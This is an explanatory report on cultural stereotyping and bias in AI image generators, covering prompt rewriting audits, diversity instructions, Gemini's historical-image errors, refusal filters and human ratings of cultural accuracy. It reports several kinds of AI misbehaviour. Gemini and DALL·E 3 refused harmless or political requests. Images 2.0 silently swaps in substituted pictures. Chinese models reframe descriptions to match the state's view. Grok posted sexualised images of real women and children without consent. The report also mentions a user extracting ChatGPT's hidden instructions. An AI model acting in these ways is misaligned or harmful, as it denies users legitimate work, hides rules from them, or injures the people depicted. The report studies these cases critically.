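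If one person types "a living room" and another types "a living room in Finland", the language model has to add details to both prompts. The two rewrites should differ, since there would be little point in naming Finland if the room came out the same. But the language model also determines how they differ, and the details it adds can be odd. For "a lawyer in Finland", typed in Finnish, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 produced a rewrite with a dark suit, a briefcase and a "Nordic street scene with snow-dusted buildings and a subtle Finnish flag motif", although the prompt didn't mention winter. Snow, pine and birch are among the words this system adds most distinctively for Finland, so the living room could well get a snowy forest outside its window.

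DALL·E 3 can also add national stereotypes when it rewrites prompts. It turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree. A person doing sports in Egypt became a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

Rewrites of prompts that name no country aren't neutral either. Google's Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a smiling man and woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL·E 3 turned "a family" into five people, each of a different ethnic background, probably because OpenAI had instructed the rewriter to vary race.

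### The WORLDVIEW audit

Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW to measure what rewriters add. They started with 280 everyday prompts in English, 20 on each of 14 subjects, including housing, work, politics, policing and advertising. They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, so "a living room" became "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They did this for 31 combinations of place and language, in 15 languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Switzerland appears in German, French and Italian, and Finland in Finnish and Swedish. With the 280 originals, the benchmark has 8,960 prompts.

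The researchers sent every prompt to three commercial systems: DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. The systems refused some prompts and returned 8,808, 8,960 and 8,855 rewrites, respectively.

Their first measure, markedness, is how far a rewrite departs from the rewrite of the same prompt with no country. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists:

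$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \text{similarity between the two rewrites}$$

A score of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction. A place's score is the average over its prompts.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom was next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. So when a prompt names no country, its rewrite is most similar to the rewrite of a prompt that names the United States. Lyu and colleagues found a consistent result in the images, where naming the United States changed almost nothing.

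The size of these gaps is harder to interpret. The Finnish prompts differ from the no-country prompts in both language and place, while the American prompts differ only in place. Language can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Germany came third with prompts in German. Rewriting is also partly random, so two rewrites of "a living room" with no country named would differ somewhat too. Some of the American score may therefore be chance, but Urman and colleagues don't report how much such rewrites differ.

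High markedness isn't necessarily a fault, because a rewriter with detailed knowledge of Finnish homes would also score high. The researchers therefore also measured cultural flattening, which means reducing a culture to the same few features whatever the subject.

For this, they listed the words that each rewrite added to the prompt, leaving out filler and the names of countries, cities and landmarks. They then looked for distinctive words, which a system adds often for one place and rarely for the others. The flattening score combines two shares:

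$$\text{flattening} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

A place's flattening score is the average of its prevalence and its spread. Prevalence is the share of the words added to the place's prompts that are distinctive of it. Spread is the share of its prompts that gained at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 18% of the words added for a country are distinctive of it, and 90% of its prompts gained at least one of the top ten, its flattening score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

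The researchers want a high score to require both high prevalence and high spread, but an average doesn't require both. A country with 40% prevalence and 50% spread would score 0.45, below the 0.54 of the country in the example. A geometric mean (the square root of the two shares multiplied together) would reverse the order, giving this country about 0.45 and the one in the example about 0.40. Spread is more informative than prevalence because high spread means that the same few words keep appearing in prompts about policing, advertising and family life. High prevalence might only mean that the language model has plenty to add about a country.

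### Chalets, snow and pyramids

The table lists, in order, the five most distinctive words that each system added for each of five places. The words for Switzerland come from the German prompts.

| Place | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |
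| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet | alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley |
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |

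(A galabeya is a long robe, koshary a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, and a felucca a Nile sailing boat. *Papel picado* is cut-paper bunting, and talavera is glazed pottery.)

Every place has a list like this, because some words will always rank highest. The American list also contains clichés, such as eagles and picket fences. The systems differ in how widely they apply these words. For the Swiss and Nordic entries, rewriting added at least one of the top ten words to between 77% and 96% of prompts. All three versions of Switzerland scored above 0.48 for flattening in every system, and Finland with Swedish prompts reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores, because their distinctive words were either generic or appeared mostly in prompts where they belonged.

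The evidence for Egypt and Mexico comes mainly from the word lists. "Pyramid" is the most distinctive word for Egypt in all three systems, and all three add *papel picado* and tacos for Mexico. Some other clichés are less consistent. The sombrero and the mariachi band are missing from GPT-Image-1.5's top ten, and Imagen's list for Egypt includes an everyday Egyptian dish. Urman and colleagues decided themselves which words were stereotypes, and they acknowledge that people from these places might disagree.

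Urman and colleagues summarise their results as a bias against "non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts". That description fits markedness fairly well but flattening poorly. Switzerland and Finland, both rich European countries, are among the most flattened places in the audit. Romania is much poorer and isn't English-speaking, yet it is among the least flattened, along with the United States. Australia is English-speaking, but like Switzerland, it has a few distinctive words that appear in almost all of its rewritten prompts.

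One possible explanation is that snow, lakes and mountains can go behind nearly any subject, including a lawyer, while a sombrero can only be added where there is someone to wear it. Another is that countries foreigners know mostly from holiday brochures may have a narrower image online. Nobody has tested either idea. Neighbouring countries that share a stereotype may also score too low, since a word that a system adds for every Arab country isn't very distinctive of Egypt.

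The score doesn't measure how much a stereotype matters to the people depicted. A Swiss person may only laugh at a chalet in a picture of an election, but an Egyptian has more reason to object to pyramids behind a jogger, because the picture represents a modern country of more than 100 million people with ancient monuments.

### Does the rewrite change the picture?

An image model might draw the chalet even without the rewrite, so the rewrite may not be the source of the stereotype. Across the three systems, places with more distinctive rewrites also tended to have more distinctive pictures, and on average between 33% and 46% of the words that distinguished a place's pictures also distinguished its rewrites. But these figures don't establish that the rewrites caused the differences in the pictures.

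Urman and colleagues therefore used SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two image models with downloadable weights and no built-in prompt rewriter. They gave each model the original English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, then gave it GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites of the same prompts, keeping all other settings the same. A vision model described the pictures, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions. Each country had about 270 matched pairs, and the table shows some of the clearest changes.

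| Country | Word in the description | Image model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | FLUX.2-dev | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | rain | FLUX.2-dev | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | FLUX.2-dev | 0% | 14.3% |
| United States | suburban | FLUX.2-dev | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India | kurta (a long, loose shirt) | FLUX.2-dev | 7.8% | 16.7% |
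| India | unpaved | SDXL Lightning | 6.7% | 0% |

Both columns use the same image model, so its own biases can't explain the difference. The rewrites added the flags and the rain. Some additions have more to do with prettiness than with culture, such as the sunrises and sunsets that SDXL Lightning drew for Australia and the United States.

India is a partial exception. Even with the original prompts, the image models set the Indian pictures apart with features such as bindis, dhotis and curry. The rewrites added others, such as marigolds, *rangoli* (patterns drawn on the ground) and the Taj Mahal. They also removed the unpaved streets and most of the doorways from SDXL Lightning's pictures. This replaced one stock image of India with another, though someone tired of seeing the country portrayed as poor might well prefer the new one.

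The researchers also found that markedness in the pictures rose clearly for all four countries with FLUX.2-dev and for all but India with SDXL Lightning. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping because they seem to have compared both sets of pictures with ones made from unrewritten prompts that named no country, so any added detail could raise the score. With FLUX.2-dev, the typical rise was largest for the United States, which is supposedly the default. The flattening score also rose for every country with both models, most of all for the United Kingdom, by 34% with SDXL Lightning and 52% with FLUX.2-dev. With only four countries, the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain those increases.

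The experiment shows that one rewriter's text can cause stereotyped pictures, but not how much of the stereotyping in DALL·E 3 or Imagen came from their rewriters, which the researchers couldn't control. They chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, as the rewriter for their test, and a larger model might write differently. They also left out the places with the most flattened rewrites, because changing the language of a prompt can change the picture on its own.

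During peer review, the researchers added a check on Switzerland. They generated images from prompts in German, French and Italian, from English prompts ending "in Switzerland", and from GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites of those English prompts. Although the rewrites were also in English, they added cultural features such as fondue and lederhosen. Lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss, so the rewriting seems to have added an error as well as a stereotype. The check makes it less likely that the result is limited to English-speaking countries, but no such check has been done for Finland, Egypt or Mexico.

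Automatic rewriting may also help explain Lyu and colleagues' finding that naming China makes pictures more hierarchical. Their tests included rewriting, so when Nano Banana 2 drew a guest bowing to an older host, a language model may have added the bow to the prompt.

The audited systems are already dated. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, DALL·E 3 was due to be removed from the company's API in May 2026, and cljdoc, a site that hosts software documentation, gives 30 June as the end date for Google's Imagen service. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of GPT-Image-2.6 on 4 November. Newer language models may rewrite prompts better, or they may add more detail but keep the same stereotypes.

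Rewriting can also reduce stereotypes. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had language models modify prompts for Stable Diffusion and Flux, and the images became more varied and less biased. With elaborate prompts, though, the images sometimes strayed from what the user wanted.

### When users know what they want

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewriting hinders such users in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave each participant a picture and 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants earned $4, and the best-performing fifth earned an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL·E 2, the newer DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts, which no participant knew was happening.

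*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* had 1,891 participants in its first version and has 1,893 for this task in its 2026 revision. The study used CLIP to score how similar each generated picture was to its target. On average, people using DALL·E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL·E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Automatic rewriting reduced that gain to 0.0069, removing 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%).

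The researchers also ran the DALL·E 2 group's prompts through DALL·E 3 and found that about half of the gain came from the model alone. The other half came from people adapting to the better model, for instance by writing prompts that were 24% longer. Adapting is harder when a hidden step keeps changing the words. The rewrites often added or altered details, which doesn't help someone trying to copy a picture.

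The true effect of rewriting may be somewhat larger, because some prompts for plain DALL·E 3 were rewritten too. The only way to stop the rewriting was to add a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone, and GPT-4 didn't always comply.

The 2026 revision adds a second task, in which 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary clients, such as a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Rewriting raised DALL·E 3's advantage in this task by 3.2%, which could easily be chance. A language model judged the logos, so the result may not match what real clients would choose.

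Rewriting therefore causes users the most trouble when they have a particular picture in mind, and little or none when any good picture will do. An estate agent who wants to show a specific flat in Helsinki will notice the snowy forest that rewriting added and try to remove it. A student in Brazil who types "a living room in Finland" for a school project has no reason to object, and may conclude that Finns usually live in forests.

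## What companies decide: diversity instructions and refusals

OpenAI almost certainly didn't decide to put the snowy forest outside a Finnish living room, but companies do make some choices about images deliberately. They instruct generators to vary the people they draw, and they prohibit some pictures entirely.

### Equal probability

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would produce pictures that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company didn't give the starting rate, so this could be a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

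It didn't explain the technique either, and users soon suspected that it was adding words to their prompts. *ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), cites one complaint from that month by a user whose character changed ethnicity between pictures.

In December 2023, Derek Leben got ChatGPT to print its standing instructions, which he and Vincent Conitzer describe in *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (2024). The instructions required ChatGPT to give every person a gender and a "descent" when it rewrote a user's prompt for DALL·E 3. It couldn't use vague words like "diverse" or give everyone in the same occupation the same gender or race. The instructions listed six examples of descents (Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White) and required that they "all have EQUAL probability."

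It's an odd list. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, so a model that used only these six labels would make a third of the people white, a sixth of them Black and none of them East Asian. By Conitzer and Leben's figures, about 6% of American doctors are Black, so the rule would show nearly three times as many. (Whether a generator should match the real share is a separate question.)

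A month later, Conitzer found that the rule was gone. Neither of them knows why OpenAI removed it. The instructions they saw in February 2024 were mostly about copyright and the likenesses of real people.

The practice of assigning ancestries seems to have lasted longer outside ChatGPT. Urman and colleagues collected DALL·E 3's rewrites through OpenAI's programming interface in January 2025, a year after the rule had disappeared from the app. Their example of a family whose five members all had different ethnic backgrounds comes from those rewrites.

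### Gemini's Founding Fathers

Google ran into trouble with the same idea. At the start of February 2024, it let its chatbot Gemini make pictures of people. Within three weeks, social media users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Google then stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

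Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, including violent or sexual pictures and likenesses of real people. Google also wanted the images to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, he wrote, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

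According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He wrote that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Google, he added, had never wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

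Raghavan's explanation accounts for the pictures of the pope better than for the refusals, because he doesn't say what made the model more cautious. He also doesn't say whether "tuning" meant retraining the model or writing instructions for it. He reminds readers that all language models hallucinate, or make things up, but that is irrelevant here because the pictures erred in the direction Google had tuned for.

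Critics disagreed about Google's motives. Fortune (2024) quotes Elon Musk calling Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist". Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw an honest attempt that went wrong. Semafor describes earlier criticism of the opposite kind, that tools from OpenAI and others showed professionals as mostly white and put Black people in stereotypical roles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias".

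Good faith seems the more likely explanation, because the football example describes a reasonable aim and a company gains nothing from a picture of a Black Nazi. But good faith doesn't explain how the failure on a prompt as obvious as the Founding Fathers got through testing.

Google let users generate images of people again in August 2024, starting with paying users. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark that penalises both too little variety when a prompt leaves a person's characteristics open and too much when it doesn't, as with a prompt for a pope.

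*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) tested what users thought of such interventions by having people choose generated images for a collage. They tended to reject Gemini-style diversity as inaccurate and inauthentic. People cited diversity as a reason for choosing an image 48% of the time when the system tied the different pictures to real political disputes about the subject, compared with 28% when it simply diversified them. They seem to have objected more to the lack of a reason for the variety than to the variety itself.

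### The cost in historical scenes

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much such instructions reduce accuracy. They had GPT-4o list historical events and the groups of people who took part, then used Wikipedia to label the races or genders involved. This gave 756 test cases. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93% of the labels correct.

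The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories. One score is the share of categories a picture gets right, either by including one that was present in the real group or by leaving out one that wasn't. A picture of the Founding Fathers that shows White, Black and Latino men gets five of the seven categories right and scores 71%.

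| Instruction to DALL·E 3 | Racial categories right | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Two versions of a diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, after the language model reasons about who was there | 62.9–64.8% | 1.5–1.6 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

(The last column converts the published diversity scores into numbers of groups.)

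The instructions lowered DALL·E 3's score by about eight percentage points, but they weren't the main reason for its errors, since it got more than a third of the categories wrong without them. OpenAI's prompt rewriter may have caused some of those errors by adding ancestries to the supposedly plain prompts, but it can't have caused all of them, because Stable Diffusion has no such rewriter and scored only 63.7%. The software that sorts the faces also makes mistakes.

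The added phrase also explicitly calls for diverse groups, so a model that draws them is following the instruction. A better-written instruction could make an exception for historical subjects. The last two rows of the table suggest that this works. Reasoning before drawing recovered most of the lost accuracy, and looking up the facts raised accuracy above its original level.

Image models also get history wrong in ways that have nothing to do with diversity. *Synthetic History* (2025) examined 30,000 pictures from three models and found modern objects in pre-modern scenes, along with implausible mixes of people. (For the mixes, the yardstick was a language model's estimate of who would have been there.)

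OpenAI's March 2025 system card for 4o image generation, which succeeded DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, reports a test of both models on prompts such as "The founding fathers". The people in the pictures had the expected race or gender 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with 4o. OpenAI considers this test essentially solved, but it deliberately chose prompts with only one right answer. A prompt without one, such as a crowd in a medieval Mediterranean port, would be harder.

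### From instructions to training

The same system card gives unusually detailed figures on whom the generators draw when a prompt describes one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", without specifying race or gender.

| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
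| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

By March 2025, ChatGPT had apparently lacked the equal-probability rule for over a year, which may be why 90% of the people in DALL·E 3's images were white.

The newer model shows a wider range of people, but the mix doesn't match the world's population. More than half of humanity lives in South, East and Southeast Asia, while people the software classified as Indian, East Asian or Southeast Asian make up only 4% of 4o's pictures. East Asians appear less often than before. The mix doesn't really match the US population either, since only 5% are Latino. OpenAI no longer claimed to be aiming to reflect the world's population. It wrote that there was no single correct balance and that it eventually wanted defaults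 that suit each user's location.

Gender changed less. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 of 4o's pictures showed the same gender. The bottom rows are also a generous measure of diversity, because one exception in 20 pictures is enough for a prompt to count as varied. If a prompt produces a woman 5% of the time, there's a 64% chance that at least one of 20 pictures will show a woman.

OpenAI planned to improve these results by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. That may well work better than the old rule's list of six descents, but it's harder for outsiders to inspect. Leben could read the old rule by asking for it, which nobody can do with a mixture of training pictures.

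Since then, OpenAI has published less. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its September card for Images 2.5 gives demographic figures or mentions a diversity instruction. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the subjects of the card for the current version, Images 2.6, as capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, so any rule or tendency about whom to depict affects a great many pictures.

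Google's account of the Gemini case doesn't include the text of the old instructions, if there were any, or describe what would replace them.

### What the filters stop

Companies are more open about refusals. To test Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and counted how often the generator made a harmless picture, how often a filter blocked the request or the result, and how often a forbidden picture got through. The table gives the figures for the larger of the two new models.

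| Subject | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other, including religious figures and satire | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary requests, because the prompts were meant to cause trouble. But they show that the system nearly always blocks the sexual prompts, while most of the political ones produce a picture that OpenAI finds acceptable.

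OpenAI doesn't define in the card what makes a political or religious picture unacceptable. It lists "religious satire" among the things to protect against, without naming any religion or explaining how harsh the satire has to be. Mocking clergy is an old tradition in France, while blasphemy is a serious crime in Pakistan. One worldwide rule can't follow both norms, and users can't tell from the card which one it follows.

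Stricter filters also block more requests that the rules allow. When OpenAI tested 4o image generation with prompts from outside testers, 4.5% of results broke its rules and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chatbot could also refuse requests, rule-breaking results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts more like everyday use, the wrongful refusal rate was 0.7%.

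Partly for this reason, OpenAI loosened its rules in March 2025. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, its head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, wrote that she wanted to replace blanket refusals with rules aimed at real-world harm, and argued that AI companies' employees shouldn't decide what people may create. A refusal can also express a value, as one of her examples shows. The model used to refuse requests to make someone in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or looking Asian was somehow offensive.

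OpenAI's employees still decide where real-world harm begins, and their rules on public figures changed considerably in three years. In 2022, DALL·E 2 rejected attempts to depict public figures. By February 2024, ChatGPT was instructed to draw someone of the same gender and build who didn't look like the person. Since March 2025, it has been able to draw adult public figures unless they opt out, though not in pictures that break other rules. OpenAI's reasons included allowing satire and political speech. But a rude cartoon of a king, which is ordinary satire in London, can be a crime in Bangkok. The opt-out lets the king decide whether ChatGPT can draw him, but it gives no say to Thai viewers, who might be offended or amused.

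Rules about nudity can also change who appears in innocent pictures. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes how OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training images in favour of narrower ones. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw them.

### Politics in two countries

American companies' political rules mostly concern elections. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a filter for unsafe images, compares several companies' policies, including Midjourney's ban on making pictures for political campaigns. The filter's own definition of political content is much broader and includes politicians, ballot boxes, protests, rallies and political flags. A company that blocked everything on that list would prevent a history teacher from generating a picture of a suffragette march.

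A rule can also apply unequally in practice. When Urman and colleagues sent their everyday prompts to three commercial generators, Google's Imagen refused none. DALL·E 3 refused many of the political ones, with refusal rates of 72% for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine (with prompts in Ukrainian) and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for the English-speaking countries.

The researchers report in the body of their paper that DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 both disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places, but their appendix supports this only for DALL·E 3. GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20% of prompts on any subject, and the researchers describe "no major skews" for that model in the appendix.

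Taiwan is a democracy, so authoritarian government can't fully explain DALL·E 3's refusals. The filter may have treated places in the news for conflict as risky, or it may have handled Chinese and Ukrainian less well than English. The country and the language changed together, so the audit can't separate these explanations. In either case, a Taiwanese teacher who wanted a picture of an opposition politician was much less likely to get one than an American teacher.

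In China, the state sets the main political rules. Its regulations on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A Chinese company can be stricter than these rules but not more lenient, whereas OpenAI could loosen its policy on public figures on its own.

The better evidence on how these rules work in practice comes from language models rather than image generators. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares refusals by Chinese and American models. For the Chinese models as a group, it wasn't statistically clear that they refused political requests more than their general tendency to refuse would explain. There was clearer evidence that their refusals depended on whether a request touched on China's own politics.

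Counting refusals may also miss a growing part of the problem. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) ran 21,708 trials on nine models that describe pictures. In newer generations of Chinese models, open refusals became rarer and descriptions that matched the state's view became more common, mainly when the conversation was in Chinese. If Chinese image generators have changed in the same way, a user who asks for a picture of a protest might get one of a cheerful parade instead of an error message. This is a guess, but worth testing.

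American generators have made a similar change for different purposes. OpenAI trained the "thinking mode" of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. On prompts designed to cause violations, 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. For most forbidden requests, changing the request is probably kinder than refusing it, and the picture may still be useful. But users who get a substituted picture may not learn that a rule exists, as they would from a refusal.

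### Grok and the American cinema

Critics of OpenAI mostly complain about what its generators refuse to draw, while critics of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, objected to images it produced. From late December 2025 into January 2026, Grok responded to requests on the social network X by publicly posting sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. The people depicted had not consented to the pictures being made or posted.

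Indonesia and Malaysia responded by temporarily blocking Grok in January, and the Philippines soon did the same. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the country's online safety law, and the European Commission opened one under its rules for large platforms. California's attorney general also began an investigation. These three investigators left the service running in the meantime.

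xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, which did nothing for the women in the pictures. A few days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Officials in Jakarta, London and Sacramento all objected to sexual pictures of real people made without consent. There was little disagreement about values on this issue, so the blocks in Southeast Asia were not simply conservative countries objecting to American permissiveness. The officials differed mainly in how quickly they could act and whether they were willing to block a whole service.

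Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow topless pictures of imaginary adults, in line with what American R-rated films show, and that the rules would vary elsewhere according to local law. Many Indonesians would object to such pictures even though no real person appears in them. Musk's rule uses American films as the default and adjusts for other countries' norms only where those norms are law.

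## How people judge the pictures of their own cultures

Software can count the snowy forests in a set of pictures, but it takes a Finn to judge whether a living room looks Finnish. Several research teams have therefore asked people to judge pictures of their own countries. One of the most detailed studies is CulturalFrames, the benchmark in which Nayak and colleagues found a picture of a Hindu wedding with no priest.

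### Stated and unstated expectations

CulturalFrames covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. The researchers took descriptions of local customs from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource, and used GPT-4o to turn them into short prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and holidays. After three local people checked each prompt, 983 remained. Four image models (GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux 1.0-dev) made 3,637 pictures from them. Google's filters blocked 290 of the prompts for Imagen 3, mostly because they involved children.

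Three people from the relevant country judged each picture. They gave it 1 if it matched the prompt completely, 0.5 if it matched partly and 0 if it didn't match. For anything below 1, they also recorded which kind of expectation the picture had missed. An explicit expectation is one that the prompt states. For example, the prompt may say that visitors take off their shoes before they enter a Hindu temple, but the picture shows them walking in with their shoes on. An implicit expectation is something the prompt leaves out because local people take it for granted, like the priest at the wedding.

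The picture got less than full marks in 44% of the ratings. The failure rates in the paper's summary, 68% for explicit expectations and 49% for implicit ones, are shares of that 44%, not of all ratings. Out of every 100 ratings, about 22 reported only an explicit fault, 14 only an implicit one and 8 both. So the models failed more often to draw what the prompt asked for than to include what local people expected but the prompt didn't mention. GPT-Image matched the prompt best, with an average score of 0.85, and Flux did worst, with 0.63.

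About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil were about explicit faults, compared with about a third of those from Japan and Iran. People in Japan and Iran mostly said that things like rituals, dress and local settings were missing.

The raters saw only one picture per model for each prompt, but the faults don't seem to be due to chance. The researchers made four new pictures for each of 20 prompts that had produced faulty pictures, and in every case at least three of the four had the same fault.

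Raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with how well a picture fit the prompt (0.68) than with its quality (0.45). In the side-by-side votes that developers use to train reward models, quality often matters more than fit. Preference tuning may therefore improve quality, which people care less about when a picture shows their own culture.

Following some of the raters' wishes would be risky, though. One prompt described Canadians queuing outside a mall for the Boxing Day sales, and a rater objected that nothing in the picture suggested Canada. But a queue outside a Canadian mall looks much like a queue outside many other malls, and the easiest way to satisfy this rater would be to add a maple-leaf flag. "Brazilian" and "Iranian" were among the words that raters most often marked as badly drawn. A model trained on such complaints could produce more of the cultural flattening that Urman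 and colleagues found in rewritten prompts.

### Can software stand in for these judges?

Nayak and colleagues compared the human ratings with several automatic scores. Two methods came closest to the human ratings of how well a picture fit its prompt: UnifiedReward, a reward model, and VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to score each picture and explain the score. Their correlations with the human ratings were 0.31 and 0.30, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. CLIP matched the human ratings consistently less well.

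These correlations are weak, but people's ratings correlated with one another at only 0.38, and the best of the software's scores came close to that. The explanations are better evidence that the software misses something. Four language models compared VIEScore's reasons with the raters' reasons and rated the overlap at an average of 2.19 out of 5, so VIEScore and the raters can mark down the same picture for different reasons.

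One cause is that some scoring methods check only what the prompt states. If the software's questions don't mention a sacred fire, a picture of a wedding without one loses no points. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the human raters' guidelines, but this raised its correlation with their scores only from 0.30 to 0.32.

Automatic comparisons of generated pictures with real photographs also match people's judgements poorly. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) introduces CultDiff, a benchmark built from 50 landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 foods for each of ten countries. Three people from each country saw one generated picture beside three real ones and rated it from 1 to 5 on similarity, realism and fit to the description. Standard measures of image similarity correlated only weakly with their ratings (about 0.14 at best). The researchers'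 own measure, trained on such ratings, reached 0.18.

Flux's pictures of the United States and the United Kingdom got the highest marks for matching the description in all three categories. The lowest in each category were 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing, 1.55 for South Korean food and 2.28 for Azerbaijani buildings. Bayramli and colleagues conclude that the models encode more knowledge about countries with a large online presence, but the difference between those countries and the others wasn't statistically significant. China, which they count among the well-represented countries, often came near the bottom. Each country also had its own three judges, so a low mark could come from a bad picture or strict judges. In CulturalFrames, people in Asian countries tended to give lower marks on several criteria, including picture quality.

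### Five edits later

A user who gets a picture with the wrong clothes or food can ask the generator to correct it. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested whether this helps. They used five families of image models with downloadable weights and covered six countries: China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States.

The researchers first tested ordinary image generation. Pictures from prompts that named no country were most similar to pictures of the United States, and both sets leaned towards modern rather than traditional scenes. The researchers then gave the editing models the same instruction five times in a row, for example to make a picture represent traditional clothing in Kenya. People from each country rated the original and the first, third and fifth edits.

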